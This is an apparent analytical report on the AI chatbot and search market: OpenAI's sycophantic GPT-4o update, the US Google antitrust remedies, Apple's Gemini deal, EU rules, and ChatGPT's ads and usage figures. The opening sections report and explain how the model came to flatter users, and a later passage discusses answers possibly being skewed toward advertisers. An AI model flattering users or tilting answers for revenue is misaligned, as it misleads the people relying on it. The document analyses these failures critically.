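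The problem came from the last stage of training. In this stage, OpenAI has the model write several responses to a prompt, scores them with "reward signals", and adjusts the model to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe, and others measure whether it follows the company's published rules for the model's behavior. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

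An invented example shows how an extra signal can change which reply scores higher. A user plans to spend all their savings on a doubtful business. A candid reply scores 8 on the original signals and 4 on expected thumbs-up, while a flattering reply scores 5 and 9. If the original signals count for 70% of the total, the candid reply scores higher, 6.8 to 6.2. If they count for 60%, the flattering reply scores higher, 6.6 to 6.4, and training unintentionally pushes the model toward flattery.

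OpenAI's update included changes to how the model used fresh data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believed that together they had weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

The company's checks before launch gave conflicting results. Automated tests of the model's abilities and behavior generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the model in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group and compares their reactions with those of other users. But some expert testers who talked with the model said its behavior "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and did not specifically report sycophancy.

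OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, even though employees had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but the company had not yet added their work to its release checks. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mainly with malicious users. A few people were uneasy, but the metrics were good and OpenAI went ahead with the launch.

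Complaints grew over the weekend. Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. A fault lasting only four or five days could therefore reach a very large number of people.

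OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call". It admitted that it had not announced the update because it expected the effects to be subtle, and concluded that there was "no such thing as a 'small' launch". It promised to let behavior problems block a release even when the numbers looked good, add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers' opinions and sometimes let volunteers try a new version first.

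That conclusion weakens one of the innocent explanations for short tests, that a slightly altered model needs only a slight check, because here several modest changes added up to a large one. A longer A/B test might have produced even more satisfied users, since people were rating the flattery itself. Besides more time, testers needed a way to measure flattery, and managers needed to listen to people who felt something was wrong.

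OpenAI did not mention a deadline or a rival in its explanation, but it did say that it looked at "usage patterns" in A/B tests. Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries of The New York Times reported in November 2025 that people who tried the flattering version were more likely to come back to ChatGPT each day. If managers valued that result, they had a commercial reason to discount the testers' doubts. They would have had that reason even without competitors, but a company has more cause to worry about whether users return when they can easily switch to Gemini or Claude.

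The same reporters described a message that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, sent to employees in October 2025. Turley declared a "code orange", said OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure ever, and set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI had written in August that it did not measure success by how long people spent in ChatGPT, which is compatible with wanting more of them to open it each day. Turley explicitly tied a usage target to competition, but he sent the message six months after the flattering update, so it is much better evidence about OpenAI's priorities that autumn than about the decision in April.

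## The search monopoly case, Apple and the European rules (2024–2026)

While AI companies rushed out new products, governments tried to weaken Google's dominance of search. The US Justice Department and 11 states sued Google in October 2020 over its contracts for ordinary search. ChatGPT was still two years away, and Lima-Strong (2025) recalled in *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google* that there was little sign then that AI would become one of the biggest factors in the case.

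American law allows a company to have a monopoly but not to protect it by shutting out competitors. On August 5, 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly this way. The contracts that made Google the default search engine were exclusive, and they covered about half of American searches, including those made in the search bar of Apple's Safari browser. Google paid its partners more than $26 billion in 2021, and the data and money from those searches helped it win the next contracts.

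No witness at the first trial had described generative AI as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies trial, which began in April 2025, did. The government feared that Google would use its power in search to dominate chatbots as well. Google replied that competition in AI was already fierce and that further restrictions would unfairly hold it back.

### Testimony from Apple and OpenAI

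In May, Google called Eddy Cue, Apple's head of services, as a witness. Cue testified that Google searches in Safari had fallen for the first time in 22 years, and attributed the drop to people's growing use of AI apps. Alphabet's shares fell more than 7% that day. Google responded that its total queries were still growing, including those from Apple devices.

Both statements could be true, because iPhone owners can also search in Chrome or Google's own app. A fall in Safari searches might therefore reflect a change of app as well as a move to chatbots. Judge Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia wrote in his findings of fact that the fall was "perhaps" due to chatbots, but later in the same opinion he wrote "likely".

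Apple also had a stake in the outcome. Google had paid it an estimated $20 billion in 2022, and the government wanted to ban such payments. Evidence that Google already faced serious new competition made a ban look less necessary. But Cue also said that chatbots would have to improve to compete with Google Search, and that Google was still the best choice for Apple's customers. He expected any challenge to come from companies such as OpenAI and Perplexity, and said Apple was looking at adding an AI product to Safari's search options.

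OpenAI's main witness, ChatGPT head Nick Turley, said that a chatbot needs a search engine to answer questions about recent events. OpenAI had bought results from other search providers, but these had quality problems, so it started building its own index. It had also asked Google for access to Google's results, and Google had refused.

Google did supply search results to Meta for the same purpose. It also sold a cloud service, Vertex AI, that let customers' models use information from Google Search without giving customers the ranked results. Google said this limit protected its intellectual property. So part of OpenAI's difficulty was that Google could choose which competitors to help and on what terms.

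### What the companies' documents showed

OpenAI and Google each saw the other's main product as a partial rival to its own. An OpenAI strategy document that Turley discussed in court said that ChatGPT already gave answers "without 10 blue links" but that people did not yet use it for every kind of search. A Google presentation warned that the "Search landscape is changing" and listed chatbots among the new ways to reach information. It proposed putting Google Search inside other companies' apps and browsers, alongside their chatbots.

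Sissie Hsiao, who had run Google's Gemini chatbot app, testified that the company tracked whether Gemini was taking queries from Search and had found no significant effect. Google wanted Gemini to send shoppers to Search, where it could show them advertisements. But Hsiao said that Gemini had failed if people had to search after using it. Google would therefore earn more, at least at first, from a chatbot that was less useful to shoppers.

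The companies' estimates suggest that Google's power in search had not yet carried over to chatbots. Google estimated that ChatGPT received 1.2 billion queries a day in March 2025 and the Gemini app received 140 million. OpenAI calculated that in December 2024 it had about 85% of the American market and Gemini had 7%.

Smaller companies had more trouble reaching users. Perplexity persuaded Motorola to install its app on new phones, but Motorola would not put the app on the home screen or let people open it with a spoken command. Weeks before the remedies trial, Google sent letters to three Android partners waiving contractual limits on installing and promoting rival assistants. The timing suggests the lawsuit was already changing Google's behavior.

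### The remedies ruling

Mehta issued his ruling on September 2, 2025. It gave the government less than it had asked for:

| Government's proposal | Decision |
|---|---|
| Google must sell Chrome | Refused |
| Google must sell Android if competition has not recovered after five years | Refused |
| Google may not pay for default placement | Refused, but Mehta may reconsider |
| Google may not make exclusive contracts | Granted for Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini app |
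| Google must share search data | Granted for some index data and data on users' behavior, but not for advertising data |
| Google must supply results and advertisements to competitors | Granted, largely on ordinary commercial terms |
| Google must offer users a choice of search engines | Refused |
| Google must give publishers more control over its use of their content | Refused |

Mehta's reasons for refusing to make Google sell Chrome had little to do with AI. Google had not used its ownership of the browser to break the law, and he thought that Google's dominance also owed much to the quality of its search engine. More than 80% of Chrome's users lived outside the United States, and the browser relied on Google's systems for security, updates and much else. The government's own economist, Tasneem Chipty, estimated that a sale would move only about 7% of the market to rivals.

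AI mattered more to the decision on payments. Mehta agreed that banning the payments could open up the market, but he worried about the immediate effects. If Apple kept Google as the default because customers preferred it, Google would get the same searches and save about $20 billion a year. Browser makers and phone companies would lose income, and Mozilla said its Firefox browser might not survive.

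Mehta then pointed to investment in AI. At the first trial, Microsoft's Satya Nadella had called internet search Silicon Valley's "biggest no fly zone" for investors. By 2025, investors and technology companies were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into products that might compete with search. Mehta wrote that this investment made continued payments "more palatable" and gave him hope that Google would not simply outbid a company with a better product.

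AI also led Mehta to extend the remedies to more products and companies. Google had accepted a ban on exclusive deals for Gemini. Mehta widened the ban to all of Google's generative AI products and stated that it applied to deals with Apple. Google may still pay a phone maker to install Gemini, but it may not require the company to leave out ChatGPT. It also may not make access to its app store or its payments for Search depend on Gemini's placement.

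Mehta rewrote the definition of a "qualified competitor" so that chatbot makers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity could apply for Google's data. An applicant must meet security standards and show that it plans to compete in search or with search companies.

Google's data should help other search engines most with rare queries, because Google sees far more of them than anyone else. Every search engine has enough users to learn which page answers a question about the weather, but only one person in a week may look for a part for a discontinued washing machine. Mehta cited a study in which Hunt Allcott and colleagues estimated that access to Google's data would raise the share of Bing's desktop results that people click from 23.5% to 24.8%, and shift only about one percent of the market. Smaller search engines, and Bing on phones, might benefit more because they start with less data.

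### The appeals

The US District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) filed its judgment on December 5, 2025, with terms that last six years. Google appealed on January 16, 2026, and asked for a pause during the appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026). The Justice Department and a group of states filed their own appeals on February 3.

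Google wants the appeals court to overturn the finding that it broke the law. It argues that it won "fair and square" because Apple and Mozilla chose the search engine that served their users best and earned them the most, according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*. The government wants to revive the payment ban. It says Mehta made a legal error by rejecting a ban without deciding whether competition needed one, according to MLex's *US DOJ, states argue appeal of Google Search ruling* (2026).

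The appeals court had not scheduled a hearing when the US Department of Justice filed its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) on October 21. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reported that both sides had asked for a hearing to be held as early as December 9, so the case was still undecided in early December.

The two sides have been arguing over how to carry out the remedies. In June 2026 a judge limited how much Google could learn about the companies applying for its data, according to the timeline in Law360's *United States of America et al v. Google LLC*. Without such limits, a start-up hoping to challenge Google might have to reveal its plans to it. Google has also complained that the government's demands go beyond Mehta's order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust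 Fixes*.

### Apple buys instead of building

Apple faced its own version of the replacement effect because it received a share of Google's advertising income from searches on Apple devices. Cue did not dispute that these payments had discouraged Apple from building its own search engine. A successful Apple chatbot could also reduce them.

In June 2024 Apple announced a version of Siri that would use personal information on a person's phone to answer questions and carry out tasks, but in March 2025 it said these features would take longer than expected. Apple also evaluated several AI products and chose OpenAI. In December 2024 it began adding ChatGPT to its devices, so that Siri could pass questions to it with the user's permission. Apple's agreement with OpenAI included revenue sharing.

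In January 2026 Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement to base Apple's next generation of models on Gemini, including those behind the delayed Siri. Bloomberg had reported two months earlier that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year, about a twentieth of what Google paid Apple for search in 2022. By buying a model, Apple could leave most of the cost of developing frontier models to Google, and it could change suppliers later.

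The agreement is a setback for OpenAI. ChatGPT had been the main outside AI product on the iPhone, and now its largest rival, Google, would supply the technology behind Siri. Google also gained a place on Apple's devices that doesn't depend on people continuing to search.

Mehta's order bars Google from making exclusive agreements with Apple to distribute Google's AI products, so Apple can continue to offer ChatGPT. It is less clear how the order applies to a model that runs behind Apple's own assistant. Users may never know that Gemini is involved, and Apple has little reason to run two such models for the same job. Google could become the only supplier even without an exclusive contract.

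### European rules for ChatGPT and Google

The European Union regulates the same companies under two laws. The Digital Services Act requires large online services to limit the harm they may cause, and the Digital Markets Act requires the most powerful technology companies to open their services to competitors.

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act. The threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had declared 159.1 million, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). OpenAI had about four months to comply.

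ChatGPT's designation under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) means that OpenAI must now assess and reduce the service's "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children, and undergo independent audits. OpenAI must also assess the risks of any feature likely to have a critical effect on them before launching it. This could delay some releases in Europe, although OpenAI will do the assessment itself. Google Search has had the same duties since 2023, so the designation removes an advantage ChatGPT had over it. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many practical questions to be settled only as the Commission begins to supervise the service.

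Under the Digital Markets Act, Google must share anonymised search data with other search engines. The European Commission proposed detailed terms in April 2026 and made them binding on July 16. The Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* (2026) confirms that chatbots that offer search can qualify. ChatGPT's designation does not automatically entitle OpenAI to the data, because the company must also meet the Act's definition of a search engine.

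Google's first offer had excluded chatbots. It had also removed 90% to 100% of unique queries, according to PPC Land's *EU forces 90% dominant Google to share its search data* (2026). Competitors most need these rare searches, but they are also the hardest to make anonymous, since a query that combines a name with an illness may identify someone even without account details. The Commission decided to keep much more of the data and protect it through contracts and audits. Google may charge a price based on its costs, not on what it thinks the data is worth, according to PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90% of unique queries* (2026).

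A second decision on the same day requires Google to give rival assistants access to 11 Android features that matter to AI services. People in the EU will be able to call up their chosen assistant by voice and have it perform actions in other apps, which Perplexity could not offer on Motorola's phones. Search Engine Land reported that these changes should begin in July 2027 and that neither decision includes a fine.

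### Do the rules come too late?

Critics of the American ruling say Mehta gave too much weight to competition that might never appear. Tech Policy Press' *Decision in US vs. Google Gets it Wrong on Generative AI* argues that no AI competitor has nearly as many customers as Google, and that Google is already adding AI to every product those customers use. In a brief quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, the states say that Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults" with the gains from its illegal conduct. The American Antitrust Institute, a group that favors stronger enforcement, has also asked the appeals court to ban payments for defaults.

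The growth of AI Mode inside Google Search supports the critics. When Google pays Apple to be the default search engine, it now also gets an audience for its generated answers, and a ban on exclusive Gemini contracts does not prevent that.

Earlier European rules also give reason for doubt. A University of Antwerp analysis from July 2026, cited by PPC Land, found that remedies under the Digital Markets Act had moved about six million people to Firefox, yet Google still had about 90% of the search market. That result is better evidence about browser choice than about data sharing, which had barely begun.

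ChatGPT is the best evidence for Mehta's caution. It had more than 100 million daily users by the end of 2024, before any remedy took effect. According to *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT's search volume had reached a fifth of Google's, counting only requests that trigger a web search. A company that can grow this fast without default placement probably doesn't need a court to break up Google. But OpenAI is unusual because it had a famous product and could raise $40 billion in one funding round. Perplexity and smaller search engines depend much more on being able to buy good data and get onto phones.

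For those companies, the data-sharing rules may be more useful than a ban on payments, since Mehta was probably right that Apple would keep Google as its default until a better option appeared. The rules would have helped more in 2023, before OpenAI had built its own index and Google had shown generated answers to billions of people. Mehta has said he will reconsider a ban on payments if competition does not recover.

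## OpenAI's alarm over Gemini and the move to advertising (2025–2026)

In December 2025, OpenAI declared a code red, largely because of Google's Gemini, three years after ChatGPT had prompted Google to do the same. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by then, so OpenAI had an established product to defend, as Google had in 2022. OpenAI was also about to start selling advertisements, which would bring in money but might drive some users away.

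### How Google caught up

The Gemini app grew from 450 million monthly users in July 2025 to 650 million in October. Much of that growth followed the August release of an image generator called Nano Banana, according to PPC Land. An improved version came out in late November. It could put readable text into a picture, which earlier generators could rarely do, so people could use it for slides and diagrams as well as jokes.

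Gemini 3, which Google released on November 18, probably worried OpenAI more. It outperformed OpenAI's best model on several benchmarks. Google attributed the gains partly to pre-training, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Many people in the industry had thought that further work on this stage would bring little improvement. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) also mentions rumors that many of OpenAI's own large pre-training runs that year had failed to improve on its earlier models. If the rumors were true, OpenAI had a research problem that more staff and longer hours might not solve.

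Google had other advantages. It designed its own AI chips, and nine of its products had more than a billion users each. It put Gemini 3 into Search on launch day, whereas in 2023 it had limited Bard to a group of testers for weeks. It could also pay for all this with its search advertising income, which had given it a reason to go slowly in 2022 but now allowed it to run a chatbot at a loss. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and colleagues that Google might make Gemini entirely free, which could destroy ChatGPT's subscription business.

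ChatGPT's website, meanwhile, had 5.84 billion visits in November, down from about 6 billion in October. Gemini may not have been the only cause. Axios' *OpenAI faces its toughest challenger yet* cites a report that new content restrictions, which OpenAI had designed to protect users, were already reducing engagement with ChatGPT before Gemini 3 came out.

### The memo of December 1

In November Altman had warned employees to expect "rough vibes" and "temporary economic headwinds". On December 1, he wrote that it was "a critical time for ChatGPT" and declared the code red. He wanted the chatbot to be faster and more reliable, to adapt better to each user and to answer a wider range of questions. He also wanted better image generation. The people responsible would hold daily calls, and Altman encouraged employees to move temporarily to teams that needed them.

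Newsday reported that OpenAI would delay its work on advertising, AI agents for shopping and health, and a personal assistant called Pulse. Keegan's *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Altman also paused work on the Sora 2 video app and on artificial general intelligence. The pause on artificial general intelligence is hard to take literally, since the better models that ChatGPT needed were also OpenAI's route to more general AI.

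The code red is good evidence that OpenAI felt threatened, but it was less unusual than Google's. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the company had declared several before. Earlier ones were responses to DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude.

OpenAI planned to end this one after eight weeks, in late January 2026, with a second big product update. It is unclear whether it kept to that schedule. OpenAI announced its plans for ads on January 16, before the planned end and less than seven weeks after Altman had postponed them.

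### Was GPT-5.2 brought forward?

OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.2, on December 11, ten days after the memo. BGR's *ChatGPT's Big GPT-5.2 Upgrade Expected This Week* cites a report by The Verge that OpenAI had planned the release for later in December but moved it up because of pressure from competitors. TechRadar's *OpenAI races Gemini 3 to the top with GPT‑5.2 drop this week* gave December 9 as the new target.

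Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer and business products, told reporters that GPT-5.2 had been in development for months. She said its timing was not directly related to the code red, although the extra staff and attention had helped. Her account and The Verge's can both be true, because OpenAI could have changed the release date in the almost two weeks between Gemini 3's release and the code red. Goldman reported that Altman's memo already promised a new reasoning model for the following week, so OpenAI had settled on roughly that date by the time the code red began.

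GPT-5.2's knowledge cut-off, the date at which its training data ends, supports Simo's claim about the months of work. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5.2*, noted that the cut-off was August 31, 2025. GPT-5.1's was eleven months earlier, so GPT-5.2 was not a quick adjustment to that model that OpenAI made after seeing Gemini 3.

Competition from rivals probably changed GPT-5.2's release date, but by three weeks at most. It is much less certain that this shortened any safety tests. Garner (2025) writes in *When Speed Beats Perfection* that some employees reportedly wanted more time and that OpenAI overruled them. This account is second-hand, and the employees may have wanted the time to improve the product rather than test its safety. Some customers had already been trying GPT-5.2 for several weeks, according to Kahn (2025) in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*. But customers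 mostly check whether a model does their work well. The evidence that competition shortened testing is stronger for o3, which OpenAI released the previous April.

Employees also worried that OpenAI was relying more on user feedback to improve ChatGPT, according to Inside Telecom's *OpenAI Races Ahead in a Code Red Push for GPT-5.2*. This report is also thinly sourced, but the worry was reasonable. Training on users' ratings had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic that spring, and a company trying to win back users has a strong reason to give them what they rate highly.

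### Advertisements in ChatGPT

Altman had once called advertising a "last resort". In January 2026 he justified it by citing the immense cost of running AI systems and the need to serve people who would rather not pay, Storyboard18 reported. On February 9, OpenAI began testing ads with US adults on the free version or the $8-a-month Go plan. More expensive plans stayed ad-free.

The ads are labeled and appear below ChatGPT's answer. OpenAI explained in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that it matched ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their earlier responses to ads. Someone asking for recipes might see an ad for a meal kit. According to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026), by October OpenAI was using a language model to work out what a person wanted over several turns of a conversation and running auctions for the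 ad space.

This could make some conversations very valuable to advertisers. Google often has to guess what a shopper wants from three or four words, whereas a ChatGPT user may describe their budget, their back trouble and the size of their bedroom before asking about mattresses.

OpenAI set out its rules before the test began, in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026):

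- Ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers.
- OpenAI does not sell users' data to advertisers or show them users' conversations.
- Users can turn off personalization, and OpenAI will always offer a way to avoid ads, including a paid plan.
- OpenAI does not try to maximize the time people spend in ChatGPT.
- During the test, OpenAI would show no ads to people who said they were under 18 or who seemed to be, and none near topics such as health, mental health or politics.

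OpenAI presented the last rule as a condition of the test and said it would expand as its safeguards matured. But it said the independence of ChatGPT's answers would "always remain true". Free users can also refuse ads in exchange for fewer daily messages.

### What the advertising earns

OpenAI reports its advertising income as an annualized run rate, which is revenue from a short period scaled up to a full year. The rate passed $100 million within six weeks of launch, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue* (2026). In May, OpenAI let businesses buy ads directly through its website. On August 31, it announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that the rate was $1 billion. Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, said in early December that the rate had been $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday,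 a day of heavy online shopping on November 30.

A run rate can mislead if it is based on an unusual period. One day with about $8.2 million in ad sales is enough to give an annualized rate of $3 billion. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) cautions that the latest figure may reflect a holiday peak.

If the published rate rose steadily between those dates and stays at $3 billion through December, ads will bring in roughly $0.9 billion in 2026. In April, OpenAI had expected $2.5 billion, The Daily Upside reported. The $0.9 billion would be less than 3% of the $35 billion in total revenue OpenAI has projected for the year, and less than 1% of what Google's search business earned in 2021.

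Some advertisers also have doubts. Days before the August announcement, advertising agencies complained on LinkedIn that ads in ChatGPT were not performing, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). OpenAI cited better results, including an online shop that earned three times what it spent on ads, but the company chose which examples to publish.

OpenAI has good reason to push advertising further. Its total revenue run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below what it expected, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI also expects to use up $45 billion in cash this year.

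### Does OpenAI now have Google's conflict?

OpenAI has no page of paid search links for a chatbot to replace, so it avoids the kind of cannibalisation Google feared. But advertising could reduce its subscription revenue. Ads help pay for a better free version, which gives people less reason to subscribe, although some may subscribe to avoid the ads.

OpenAI's conflict of interest over what ChatGPT's answers say is closer to Google's. By August, advertisers in most ChatGPT campaigns were bidding for clicks or for results such as purchases. If someone asks how to make enchiladas, ChatGPT could explain how to make them with what is already in the kitchen, or give a vaguer answer that makes the person more likely to click an ad for an enchilada kit. The vaguer answer would be less useful but might earn OpenAI more. Google's managers faced a similar choice when they wanted Gemini to send shoppers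 to Search.

OpenAI's rule forbids answers written to sell an advertiser's product. But *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that users cannot check whether OpenAI has subtly adjusted its answers, because they have no access to its training data or methods. Labeling the ads does not let users check this. The adjustment need not be deliberate. If OpenAI chose between two versions of ChatGPT partly by how much revenue each brought in, it could end up favoring the one with less complete answers, even if nobody had told the model about advertisers.

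There is no evidence that this has happened. OpenAI says its measures of users' trust have held up since ads began, but users could hardly lose trust over a change they could not see. For now, ads are a small part of OpenAI's income, and suspicious users can easily switch to Gemini or Claude. MacRumors' *Sam Altman Declares 'Code Red' for ChatGPT, Delays OpenAI Advertising Plans* (2025) had noted that ads might push people to other chatbots. Competition therefore gives OpenAI reason both to want the money and to keep its answers honest. The temptation to compromise them will grow if advertising comes to pay for most of ChatGPT, as it does for Google Search.

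### Counting chatbot users

Estimates of how far Gemini has caught up differ widely, mostly because they measure different things:

| Measure | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the chatbot app market, January 2025 (Apptopia) | 69.1% | 14.7% |
| Share of the chatbot app market, January 2026 (Apptopia) | 45.3% | 25.2% |
| Visits to the website, November 2025 (Similarweb) | 5.84 billion | 1.35 billion |
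| Monthly users, around the end of 2025 | 810 million (estimate) | 750 million (Google's figure) |
| Weekly users, November 2026 | 1.2 billion (OpenAI's figure) | n/a |

*ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026) reports the Apptopia app figures, which put ChatGPT's lead over Gemini at less than two to one in January 2026. On the web that month, Gemini passed 2 billion visits while ChatGPT remained below its October peak of about 6 billion, so ChatGPT's lead there could have been close to three to one. The app figures leave out browser use, the web figures leave out app use, and neither covers companies that build a model into their own software or people who read Gemini's answers inside Google Search.

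An invented example shows why monthly users, weekly users and visits can't be compared either. Chatbot A has 40 people who use it once every day and 60 who use it once a month. Chatbot B has 60 people who use it once every day. In a 30-day month, the results are:

| Measure | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly users | 100 | 60 | 63% |
| Users in an average week | 54 | 60 | 47% |
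| Visits in the month | 1,260 | 1,800 | 41% |

Google reports monthly users for Gemini, while OpenAI reports weekly users for ChatGPT, so comparing the two figures directly overstates Gemini's relative popularity. The estimate of 810 million monthly users for ChatGPT also looks too low, because OpenAI was already reporting more than 800 million weekly users, and everyone who uses a product in a given week also counts as a user for that month. Unless almost all of ChatGPT's monthly users used it every week, its monthly total was higher, and its lead over Gemini larger, than those figures suggest.

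*ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) reported in June 2026 that ChatGPT had lost its majority. Apptopia had already put its share below half in January, so the two figures must rest on different measures or different sets of chatbots. Apptopia also found that one in five AI users had several AI apps, so ChatGPT's share can fall when its users add Gemini, even if none of them leave.

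ChatGPT has kept growing. Adam Fry, who leads OpenAI's consumer products, said on November 2, 2026, that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, up from 1 billion two months earlier, according to Sacra. That is about 50% more than when Altman declared the code red.

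## Whether chatbot users search less

ChatGPT threatens Google's search business only if people use it in place of a search engine. Adam Fry told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz at an OpenAI dinner in New York on November 2, 2026, that ChatGPT handled roughly a fifth as many "search-like queries" as Google. Schwartz (2026), in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*, found the figure surprising because Google says its own search volume is at an all-time high. Both companies could be right, since people may be asking more questions than before. But Fry's figure depends on which queries he counted as "search-like".

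### Two definitions in one interview

Fry gave Kantrowitz two definitions of a search. In *OpenAI Says ChatGPT’s Search Volume Is Now a Fifth of Google’s*, Ehsan (2026) quoted him as including anything that "a user would have traditionally gone to a traditional search engine for". Hayden Field of The Verge reported the other definition: "Every time you ask a question and go search the web, that's a search." According to *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, which cites Field's article, OpenAI did not count requests that ChatGPT answers without a web search, such as defining a term, as searches.

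The definitions overlap, but each counts some requests that the other leaves out. People have long looked up unfamiliar words on Google, but ChatGPT can define most words from memory, so only the first definition counts those requests. When ChatGPT looks up a company before writing a cover letter to it, only the second definition counts the request, because people didn't ask Google to write letters. Ehsan also points out that Fry gave no figure for Google and didn't specify a period or region.

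### From 4% to 18%

Several search marketing companies had already made estimates, mostly from the same few numbers. In July 2025 ChatGPT was receiving more than 2.5 billion prompts a day, about 330 million of them from the United States, according to an Axios report cited in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT now handles 2.5 billion prompts a day*. In January 2025 Google had announced that it handled more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 13.7 billion a day. ChatGPT's daily prompts were therefore about 18% of Google's daily searches, but many of those prompts asked ChatGPT to write, edit or program something.

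Most estimates of how many ChatGPT conversations are searches use a study of 1.5 million conversations by OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard. They found that people were looking for information in 24% of conversations in July 2025, up from 14% a year earlier, Tech Digest reported. A broader category, "asking", also includes requests for advice and covers 51.6% of use. ChatGPT's search volume is about 4% of Google's if only looking for information counts as search, and about 9% if all "asking" does.

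In *ChatGPT Has 12% of Google's Search Volume*, an analysis for the marketing software company Ahrefs, Stox considered both shares too low because people also use Google to translate phrases, do sums and solve programming problems, which the economists had put in other categories. After looking at the economists' examples, Stox classed 65% of ChatGPT's use as things people traditionally searched for, which puts ChatGPT's search volume at 12% of Google's.

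seoClarity, another marketing software company, allowed for follow-up messages. A person looking for a dentist might tell ChatGPT the town, then the kind of treatment, and seoClarity would count the two messages as a single search. It multiplied 2.63 billion daily messages by the share that were searches, then divided by 1.2 to 1.4 messages per search. Its middle estimate was about 1 billion searches a day, and its full range was 3% to 8% of Google's volume.

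In another estimate, seoClarity put ChatGPT at about 1.24 billion search-like messages a day, or 7.5% of Google's volume, which implies about 16.5 billion Google searches a day. Using Stox's figure of 13.7 billion searches would raise ChatGPT's share to 9%, so part of the gap between 7.5% and 12% comes from different estimates of Google's volume.

| What counts as a ChatGPT search | Number a day | Share of Google's volume |
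|---|---|---|
| Every prompt | 2.5 billion | 18% |
| Anything people used to take to Google (Stox) | 1.63 billion | 12% |
| Requests for information or advice | 1.29 billion | 9% |
| Search-like messages (seoClarity) | 1.24 billion | 7.5% |
| Requests for information only | 0.6 billion | 4% |

Stox put Bing at 1.2 billion searches a day. ChatGPT had already passed that volume by most of these definitions, but had reached only half of it by the strictest.

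Whether an estimate counts messages or searches matters just as much. *Google Search is 373x bigger than ChatGPT search* (2025) estimated that ChatGPT received 37.5 million search-like prompts a day in 2024. It also reported that ChatGPT received a billion messages a day, 30% of which resembled searches. That is 300 million messages, so the estimate seems to have treated about eight messages as one search. Most of the apparent jump from 1/373 of Google's volume to 1/8 must therefore come from the change of method.

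Peec AI's *The real search engine market share of ChatGPT* estimated ChatGPT's search volume from clicks instead. In its data, ChatGPT sent websites 24 visits for every 4,135 from Google. If 2% of ChatGPT searches led to a click, ChatGPT would have 12% of Google's search volume, but at 10% it would have only 2.3%. Peec AI took the overlap with estimates based on usage as a sign that both were sound, but this is weak evidence because almost any result is possible with a suitable click rate.

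These figures also allow a rough check on Fry's claim. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in the summer of 2025, who each sent an average of 3.6 prompts a day. At the same rate, the 1.2 billion users it had by November 2026 would send about 4.3 billion prompts a day. Taking Stox's 65% of that gives 2.8 billion, almost exactly a fifth of 13.7 billion.

Fry's figure of a fifth fits less well if it counts only web searches. The analytics firm Semrush found that ChatGPT used web search for 34.5% of queries in February 2026, down from 46% in late 2024, according to MediaPost's *Search Fills Gaps For AI Chat Queries*. That share of 4.3 billion is about 1.5 billion, or 11% of Google's volume. Fry could still have meant only web searches, because each person may now send more prompts and ChatGPT may search more often than it did in February. But Google's volume has also grown since January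 2025, which makes a fifth harder to reach under either definition.

### People who use both

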